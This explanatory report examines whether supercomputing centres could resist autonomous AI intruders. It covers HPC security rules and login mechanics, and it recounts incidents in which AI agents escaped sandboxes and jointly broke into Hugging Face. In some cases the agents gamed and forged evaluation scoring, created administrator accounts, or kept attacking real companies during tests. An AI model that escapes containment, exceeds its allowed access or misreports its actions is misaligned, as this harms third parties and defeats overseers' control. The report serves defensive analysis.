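# Could classified and export-controlled supercomputing centres resist an autonomous AI intruder?

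## What the centres are and what an AI intruder would be

High-performance computing (HPC) uses thousands of linked processors as one machine, and a supercomputer is a large HPC system. Scientists use supercomputers for calculations far too big for an ordinary computer, such as climate models, and AI developers train models on similar machines. Governments also use them for secret work. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons laboratories simulate ageing warheads to judge whether they would still work. The best-known machine used for this is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has more than 11 million processor cores, according to *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), a newsletter from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US warheads. In June 2025 it ranked first in the world at 1.742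 exaflops, or about 1.7 billion billion arithmetic operations a second.

National laboratories, defence ministries and some universities keep weapons data, export-controlled designs and other restricted work on supercomputers. They protect it with login gateways, one-time passwords, checks on users, separation between users, monitoring of the jobs people run, and plans for responding to a break-in. The most sensitive systems have an air gap, meaning no connection to any less trusted network. Most of these defences date from a time when the only plausible intruder was a person, or a program that a person wrote and steered. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by running commands and using tools, without a person choosing each step. How well a centre could resist one depends largely on how much its defences rely on the intruder being human.

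### One job, from login to stored result

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal computers. Its first guide to supercomputers, Special Publication (SP) 800-223, is *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). The guide divides a supercomputer into four zones. The access zone connects the machine to the outside world. The management zone holds the tools administrators use to run the machine. The computing zone holds the processors that do the calculations, and the data storage zone holds the files.

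Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor wants to simulate how a missile's nose heats up in flight. The engineer starts in the access zone, the only one of the four zones that connects directly to outside networks, and logs in to a login node, the computer through which users reach a supercomputer and submit work. This usually requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which means two kinds of proof, such as a password and a token. The engineer then edits and compiles the simulation program there and tries it on a small case. Login nodes are for light work only. The US Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) manages five supercomputing centres, including one at the Army Research Laboratory in Maryland. The HPCMP's *ARL DSRC Introductory Site Guide* states that monitoring software there ends any interactive process that uses more than 15 minutes of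 processor time per core.

To run the real calculation, the engineer asks the job scheduler for a number of nodes (the computers inside the machine) for a set length of time. The scheduler is the program that queues users' work and assigns it to processors. It runs in the management zone, next to the servers that store logs and push out configurations. The engineer can send requests to the scheduler but cannot log in to that zone. Administrators can, through a separate and more closely guarded route. At the Army centre, a debugging job may run for an hour and a standard job for 168 hours (one week). Jobs in the background queue are not charged to the project and have the lowest priority.

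When enough nodes are free, the scheduler starts the job in the computing zone. Each compute node resembles an ordinary server, often with graphics processors added, and a very fast internal network lets thousands of nodes exchange intermediate results. The nodes read their input from a parallel file system in the data storage zone and write their output back to it. This file system spreads data across many servers so that thousands of processors can read and write at once. The engineer sees it as ordinary folders, but it is working space, and the Army centre may delete files there that nobody has opened for 21 days. The engineer therefore copies the results to a long-term archive, which at that centre is a robotic tape library, or takes them out through a data transfer node in the access zone.

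Most work on a supercomputer is done by software acting under a user's name for hours or days while the user does something else. Users also bring their own programs and rewrite them often. An unfamiliar program running at full load all night might reasonably worry someone on an office network, but it is normal on a supercomputer, so an AI agent's activity could resemble much of what legitimate users do.

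Security also competes with speed. Guo and colleagues observe that HPC users may value security only if it doesn't slow the machine down much, and that most systems devote their resources to performance rather than security tools. Many commercial security tools are designed for a laptop or a single server and work poorly with petabytes of files. Users also share the machine, and the separation between them can be weak.

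### Open, restricted and classified centres

What an intruder could reach depends first on the kind of centre. Open-science centres serve researchers who mean to publish, and many keep sensitive data off their machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee stated in its 2020 policy guide that its systems held only data related to scientific research, and it prohibited users from storing or handling any national security information. The University of Arizona's *Acceptable Use* policy also rules out export-controlled data. The university notes that some of its analysts are foreign nationals with full administrative rights over all files, so holding such data would create a legal problem. Open centres can still contain controlled technology. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that the systems at NERSC, its open-science centre, include proprietary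 technology from the manufacturer Cray that foreign nationals cannot access without an export licence.

A second group of centres holds restricted but unclassified work on machines that people reach over a network. It includes the HPCMP's unclassified systems, which military and civilian defence researchers, contractors, and university staff on defence grants use through a dedicated research network. The programme has been widening that access. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Parallel Works Wins DoD Contract for HPC Modernization* reports a contract for a single interface that joins the defence centres to commercial cloud services, is permitted to handle export-controlled data, and is expected to have thousands of users. Europe has comparable arrangements. According to its *Export Control* page, GWDG, a German academic computing centre, set out during 2025 to record its users' citizenship and have project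 leaders classify their projects.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs restricted machines of this sort beside classified ones, and it publishes which data may go where. Its Collaboration Zone may hold export-controlled data and most controlled unclassified information (CUI), the US government's label for material that is sensitive without being secret. Its Restricted Zone may also hold unclassified nuclear information that the law protects, and information about naval reactors. Neither may hold anything classified. (These "zones" are Livermore's own divisions of its computing centre and have nothing to do with NIST's four.)

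Classified centres make up the third group. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Secure Computing Facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons. The laboratory describes the facility as physically isolated from its open one. It places El Capitan and a smaller machine called Bengal there, and runs another network for secret national security information that is not about nuclear weapons design. The HPCMP also has classified systems.

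Isolation here means separation from less trusted networks, so an isolated machine may still be connected to other classified sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* lists what people at Los Alamos, Sandia and other Energy Department sites need to reach the classified systems from where they work, including a connection to the classified network. A classified machine may also run for a time before it is isolated. El Capitan topped the world ranking in November 2024 and moved to the closed side only at the end of March 2025, as NNSA reported.

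### Which rules govern which centre

Two sets of US export rules matter most for the restricted centres. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a wider range of goods and technology, much of it civilian with possible military uses. Export-controlled data is unclassified technical data that the law forbids giving to certain foreign persons or countries without a licence. Showing controlled source code to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" even inside the United States. For that reason, staff at Wichita State University's *Export Compliance Computing (HPC)* service check that users will only run work on the machine and will not receive things like firmware details or system-level documentation. Export law mainly governs who receives the data and contains much less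 about how to secure the computer that holds it.

NIST's SP 800-171 fills much of that gap. It lists the safeguards that organisations outside the federal government, such as contractors and universities, should apply to CUI. Defence contractors must apply them under a standard clause in their contracts, as PubKGroup's trade bulletin *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* explains. NIST's *CUI Overlay* traces each safeguard to the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, and a baseline is a starting set of controls. NIST offers low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a failure could do. The moderate baseline suits systems whose failure would cause serious harm, and the high baseline suits those whose failure would cause severe or catastrophic harm.

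Classified machines come under a different authority. The Department of Energy's *National Security System* definition covers systems used for intelligence, codes and ciphers, military command or as part of a weapon, and any system that handles information classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. By law, NIST's standards and guidelines apply to these systems only if the officials responsible for them expressly approve. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the rules instead. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) prescribes minimum standards that departments may raise.

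The two regimes overlap, since the committee wrote its instruction as a companion to NIST's guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, lists NIST's control catalogue, the committee's instruction and a special overlay for classified systems together in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, issued in June 2026, makes the heads of agencies accountable for defending their national security systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that such systems must now meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards, and that the committee can impose binding requirements of its own. It is less clear whether that requirement covers voluntary guidance like the HPC documents. Still, NIST's public texts are probably a fair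 guide to the minimum that a classified centre does, though they reveal little about what it does beyond that.

The newest of those texts is SP 800-234, which NIST announced in final form on 4 May 2026 (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). An overlay adapts a general baseline of security controls to a particular type of system. This one starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls for supercomputers, adding either guidance or explanation. Staff of Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and the HPCMP, which run classified machines, helped to write it (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), but it does not automatically bind those organisations.

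The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) tailors the 287 controls of the moderate baseline to supercomputers and adds one more, a cap on how many sessions an account may hold open at once. Its guidance restricts users to the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned them and allows only administrators to log in to the storage servers. It also loosens rules that would not work on a supercomputer. A normal organisation can list the programs it permits and block the rest, for instance, but the overlay describes such a list as impractical where users write their own software.

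In that draft, Guo and colleagues added no HPC-specific text to any of the nine controls on personnel security or the thirteen on incident response. Those controls still apply in the general form that SP 800-53 gives them for any office network. The final version tailors 60 controls, the same number as the draft, so a large change in these two families is unlikely, though some controls could have been swapped for others. The omission is understandable for human users, since screening an employee works much the same whatever computer they will use. It leaves more questions open about AI agents. Guo and colleagues mention AI as something that supercomputers train and that security should protect, but they give no guidance on an AI agent as a user or as an intruder.

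### Three ways an AI agent could come in

A directed agent is an AI agent that people have set to break into a system. Its backers choose the target, pay for the computing and can supply what the software lacks, such as a stolen password or an accomplice inside the building. This is the most familiar case for a defender because it resembles ordinary hacking by a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, except that the agent can do more work at once and doesn't need rest.

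An undirected agent enters a system nobody told it to enter, while pursuing some other task. For example, an agent working on a hard calculation might run short of data or processing time and find a way into a machine that has both. No enemy has picked the centre as a target, so intelligence about hostile governments gives no warning. The agent's task may not require the centre's secrets, but it could still do harm by using up processing time, altering files or moving restricted data somewhere it should not be.

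An admitted agent is one that a centre or one of its users has deliberately given access. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have built an agent that simplifies engineering models on plain-language instructions. NNSA reports that the agent can remove every hole below a certain size in under a second, a task that used to take hours or days. The work supports simulation at a weapons laboratory, but NNSA does not say that the agent runs on a classified machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) expects El Capitan to support AI assistants trained on classified data. An admitted agent becomes an intruder if it goes beyond what its users have allowed, for example by opening another project's files to finish its own job. It is then an undirected agent that started on the inside.

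The usual terms of computer security fit these cases badly. In their 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues define insider threats as coming from "people within the organization" and divide them into accidental and malicious. An admitted agent that oversteps is within the organisation but is not a person. It may also fit neither category, since it could deliberately choose every step towards the files without intending harm.

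### What it would mean to resist

"Resist" can mean at least three things: keeping the intruder out, noticing it soon after it gets in, and limiting the damage. A centre can do well at one and badly at another. The damage might be copied secrets, stolen processor time, or results that are lost or silently altered. An air gap helps mainly to keep intruders out, while job auditing helps mainly to detect them. Job auditing means recording and examining what users run, when, with which resources and for which project. Limiting the damage is harder for a supercomputer than for an office network because, as Guo and colleagues note, the files are so large that centres often do not back up users' data. An admitted agent is already inside, so the centre can only detect it and limit the damage.

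A defence can pass these tests against people and fail them against software if it relies, without anyone having said so, on some limit that all people share. There are six such limits to look for:

- Working speed. A person takes time to read the output of one command and type the next. If staff review alerts every morning, that may be soon enough to catch a human intruder in the middle of the work, and far too late for an agent that finished overnight.
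- Attention. People get bored and tired and skip the manual. A system so complicated that few outsiders would bother to learn it gets some protection from that, which it would lose against an agent able to read all of the documentation.
- The number of people. Skilled intruders are scarce, and each can work on only a few targets at a time. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of one agent.
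- Fear of punishment. OLCF's policy guide warns users that misuse can bring criminal and civil penalties, and HPCMP users sign an agreement that forbids them to share their accounts. Such warnings may restrain an agent's backers. It is doubtful that they restrain the agent itself in the same way, and an undirected agent has no backers to frighten.
- A body. A person can be in only one place, and may have to show up there to collect a token or enter a secure building.
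- A legal identity. Clearances, citizenship checks and export licences all attach to a named person with a history that investigators can look into.

The last two can work in the defender's favour. An undirected agent cannot collect a token in person or present a passport, so a check that truly requires either should stop it, at least until it finds a person to help or a session that a person has already opened. A directed agent's backers can do both for it. Some defences do not depend on any of the six limits. A correctly set file permission blocks a program just as it blocks a person, and neither can use a network connection that does not exist.

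## What AI agents have done to real and test networks

No published report describes an AI agent breaking into a supercomputing centre. The evidence on what an agent could do there comes from company networks that agents have entered, an AI developer's research cluster, and simulated networks built for testing. Most of this evidence dates from the second half of 2026.

### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

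In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

People directed these agents and chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They ran several copies of Claude at once and told it it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then scouted the networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen credentials and sorted through the data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting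 to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closing accounts and warning victims as it went.

During the intrusions, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

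Security researchers criticised the report at the time because Anthropic published no technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders or check the story. Critics also wondered why a Chinese state group would run a secret operation through an American company that can watch its customers' accounts, when it could have used Chinese models. Anthropic also had to correct its figure for peak speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate and depends on how one counts the work. The broader claim, that a model can carry out most of an intrusion, has since become much easier to believe.

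There may have been other campaigns of this kind. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case so far had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent must break into a target program. To see the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model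 was responsible for nearly all of it.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment with no open route to the internet or to other agents. Nobody told any of them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although they had been assigned to hack something else.

The sandboxes could all reach one internal server, from which agents could install software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes on that server. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. Staff then found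 that agents had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline, closed the known holes and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were leaving notes again by a different method, and they soon found another way to reach the internet.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

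Many of these agents had been assigned an exercise that turned out to be impossible. They looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret text that counts as proof of success. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text. Much of the work on the board went into fooling this check, and the agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could simply have submitted the text.

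The attack took about three days. On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, and shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data, and hundreds of others left their own tasks to join in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the loss as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no sign that the agents altered the company's public models and datasets.

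The agents divided up the work much as a team of people would. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents that were about to run out of budget to run experiments likely to spoil the recruits' own exercises. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it were very long-lived. METR also found conflicts and duplicated effort. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scoring.

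In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and often that it was unethical. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board joined anyway, because they expected the results to help the group. METR reports no sign that fear of punishment, which might have stopped an employee, deterred any of them.

Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. The examples were small tests that a reader could easily spot, and they were meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

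Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the agents. Its staff then used AI agents to go through the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events and rebuilt the timeline in hours rather than the days they would normally expect. When the company announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about other activity inside its own network. It linked its agents to the break-in the next day, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

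It is unclear how much of the attack the defenders stopped. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

The alert on 19 July concerned agents that had broken out of their containers inside OpenAI and gained full administrator control of a cluster in its research environment. In a separate run that day, agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to become administrators again. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

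No person picked the target or planned any step of the attack, but human choices helped the agents at several points. OpenAI gave many of its sandboxes the same credential for the package server and let a run continue after an alert. Hugging Face users had left working credentials where anyone could find them.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed in advance on the questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read it.

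### Single agents on the open internet

Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, which helped each other, Anthropic's models have broken into companies without help from other agents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude entered the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident that the original search had missed.

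All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's internet-facing application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it failed to abort its task.

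The case that most worries Anthropic is that of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To register with PyPI, it had needed an email address, and to get the address it needed a telephone number. It tried to find money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email service instead. The telephone requirement is a weak version of the identity checks that a supercomputing centre makes. Mythos 5 never met the requirement, but avoided it by using another email provider. An intruder could not avoid a centre's own check in this way if everyone had to pass it.

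Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. It first treated the incidents largely as operational failures, since Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. It then reran the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the problem to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence to justify continuing. The internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

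In the reruns, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers gave it clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A plain notice that a system is real and off limits might therefore deter some undirected agents, but no centre could depend on it. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

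Anthropic detected none of the four incidents while they were happening and found them later by searching old records. It did not discover the Opus 4.6 case, from January, until August. It has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other organisations have had similar accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

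Milder cases are probably more common, and some have involved governments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The agents were working around barriers to ordinary tasks, not trying to capture anything. An undirected agent that tried to enter a supercomputing centre might well start the same way.

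### Simulated networks

Accidents are a poor measure of ability, because nobody knows how often an agent tried something similar and failed. Tests on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks, give a success rate. The AI Security Institute has published results for three ranges of increasing difficulty. The figures for the two older ranges come from a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The figures for the newest, Zero Energy, come from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

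| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
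| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11, before a fault stopped the twelfth |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The institute built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. Range designers often plant a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to discover. They planted no route in Zero Energy, so the models had to find unintended ways in, which they did without human help. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $5,000, and the scarcity of skilled intruders would protect a target much less than it used to. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations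 to reassess their resilience.

No security team was watching the simulated network, so the test can't show whether one would have caught the model in those five hours. Thesis9 also reports that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Those safeguards protect a weapons laboratory less than most organisations, because a hostile government could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, with no provider to refuse its requests.

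GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's account helps explain this. In one case a GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an attack another agent had already worked out, and in another it used a credential from the message board. A weak score in a single-agent test is therefore little reassurance about what the same model could do alongside stronger models.

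### How far the evidence carries over to a supercomputing centre

The attack on OpenAI's research environment is probably the closest recorded case to an attack on a supercomputing centre. The environment ran tens of thousands of agents, kept each one in its own compartment, and gave many of them a shared service for installing software. The agents used that service first to communicate and then to get out. Supercomputers also have services that every job relies on, such as the job scheduler and the parallel file system. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had filled its machines with agents whose task was to hack and had removed their safeguards, while a centre's users are mostly scientists running simulations.

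The Hugging Face intrusion is a poorer guide to what an outsider could do to a supercomputing centre. The agents got in because Hugging Face accepts files from the public and its servers process them automatically, whereas a supercomputing centre accepts work only from people it has approved. But the centre is more vulnerable once an intruder has logged in, because it exists to run users' own programs. The agents had to find a flaw in Hugging Face before they could run any commands there, while an agent with a valid account on a supercomputer could run them from the start.

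None of the agents in these incidents crossed an air gap. They all used existing network connections, which were there because of a configuration mistake or because a service needed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that Mythos did find flaws in classified American systems, but intelligence agencies were running it there themselves.

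Evaluators also differ over how well agents do against a hardened system. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that it finished. Irregular, the firm behind the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, tested the same model on its own tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible if Zero Energy is better defended than most company networks but falls short of what Irregular means by fully hardened. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a given supercomputing centre is closer to Zero Energy or to Irregular's fully hardened targets. The best-protected classified systems may well be closer to Irregular's targets,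 but an unclassified university machine with hundreds of users who compile their own software probably isn't. Neither evaluator has published a test on a simulated supercomputer.

Detection looks more hopeful for defenders, at least for now. The agents in July set off alerts, overloaded a server and left thousands of log entries. In Irregular's tests of how well models avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its scores for attacking networks and exploiting flaws both rose to 100. But detecting an agent helps only if somebody acts quickly. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, and the agents at Hugging Face spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours over a weekend.

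The lack of any known case at a supercomputing centre is only weak evidence that the centres are safe. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents, and a classified site might never publish one. Few agents may have tried, too. The models in these incidents were pursuing their tasks, and an agent looking for the answers to a hacking exercise has little reason to enter a weapons laboratory's network.

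Exposed or stolen credentials helped the agents in the espionage campaign, at Hugging Face and in the Mythos 5 incident. Supercomputing centres have long expected password theft, so most ask for a second proof of identity at login.

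## Remote login: gateways, one-time passwords and sessions

People usually reach an open or restricted supercomputer remotely with Secure Shell (SSH), a program that lets them type commands on a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The US Department of Energy requires two-factor login at every gateway that gives such access to its facilities, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Two-Factor Authentication*. Centres meet this requirement in different ways, and the length of time a login stays valid varies widely between them.

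### From the token to the command line

A new user first needs a token, the device or app that produces one-time passwords (OTPs). In 2020, OLCF at Oak Ridge sent new users a small fob that stayed inactive until they returned a notarised form or proved their identity in some other way. An AI agent could not do that by itself, though the people behind a directed agent might do it on the agent's behalf. At NERSC, users install the token as an app, usually on a phone. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* also lists desktop programs and password managers that work as tokens, which helps people who have no smartphone. If the password and the token are on the same computer, however, a program that controls that computer may be able to use both.

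The user then connects to a gateway, also called a bastion or jump host, a machine between outside networks and the supercomputer. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) requires everyone to go through one such machine to reach any of its systems, according to its *Using SSH*. Anyone with an account, a password and a token can use the gateway at NLR, a US national laboratory, but they cannot transfer files through it. For that they need a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of the laboratory's own network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory accepts only SSH logins, issues tokens for its Restricted Zone, and allows passwordless login only between its own machines.

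A NERSC user logs in by typing a password followed immediately by the six digits on the token. Oak Ridge users enter a PIN and a token code. OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025) states that its systems for moderately sensitive work do not accept ordinary passwords or SSH keys, and that the same code cannot be used twice in a row. Users of NASA's climate-simulation centre can log in with either a token code or a government smartcard, according to NASA NCCS's *RSA Tokens*.

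Typing a code for every connection is tedious, so many centres let one full login unlock an SSH key for a while. An SSH key is a pair of files, a private one that stays on the user's computer and a public one that the centre holds. The user's software can prove that it has the private file without sending it. At NERSC, a user who enters a password and a code gets a key that opens any number of connections for 24 hours. CSC, Finland's national centre, has a similar rule for its Roihu machine, and RWTH Aachen asks for the second factor again after 10 hours. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* lists a limit of 12 hours at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys* lists the shortest of these limits, one hour, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

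| Centre | How long before the user must prove their identity again |
|---|---|
| OLCF (moderate systems) | Every new login |
| NHR@KIT | 1 hour |
| RWTH Aachen | 10 hours |
| BriCS | 12 hours |
| NERSC | 24 hours by default |
| CSCS | 1 day by default |
| CSC (Roihu) | 24 hours |

These limits apply to new connections, so an open connection can outlast the key that started it. At Bristol, for example, the key expires after 12 hours, but the command line closes only after 24 hours without input.

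### How a one-time password works

The token and the centre's server share a secret, which is a long random number. Most phone apps combine it with the time. The app counts how many 30-second intervals have passed since the start of 1970, then feeds the count and the secret into a keyed hash function (HMAC), which turns them into a number that nobody can predict without the secret. The last six digits of that number are the code:

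code = truncate(HMAC(secret, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 1,000,000

Here t is the time in seconds, and "truncate" means taking a fixed-length piece of the result. The server does the same calculation and compares the answers. The token doesn't need to contact the server to produce a code, so a phone can do it without a signal. The weak point is the secret, because anyone who copies it can produce every future code. HPC Wiki's *Two-Factor Authentication with OTP (Admin Guide)* calls the secret extremely sensitive.

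Guessing is a poor way in. Suppose that an intruder already has a user's password, and that the centre disables a token after 100 wrong codes. Each guess has one chance in a million, so the chance of success before the cap is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The odds are a few times better if the server also accepts the codes just before and after the current one, as many do to allow for slow clocks. They are the same for a person who spends an afternoon on the 100 guesses and for an agent that makes them in a second.

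Without the cap, speed would matter a lot. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need almost four months nonstop to make a million guesses, while a program making ten a second would need 28 hours. An agent could also attack many accounts at once. If it had the passwords of 1,000 users and used up the cap on every account, it would have about one chance in ten of getting into at least one. But it would cause about 100,000 failed logins and disable nearly 1,000 tokens, which staff would be very likely to notice.

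If guesses are capped, a one-time code works against an AI intruder as it does against a human one. Its security depends more on users not typing it into a false login page. An intruder who receives a fresh code that way can use it before it expires, and AI agents make it easy to write a convincing personal message to every user of a centre.

### What a login leaves unproved

A correct code shows that someone had the token at the moment of login, but not who or what issues the commands that follow. NIST's digital identity guidelines define a session as a link between the service and the software the user is running. NIST prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials because people work around such requests, for example by storing the credentials, which defeats the purpose of the check.

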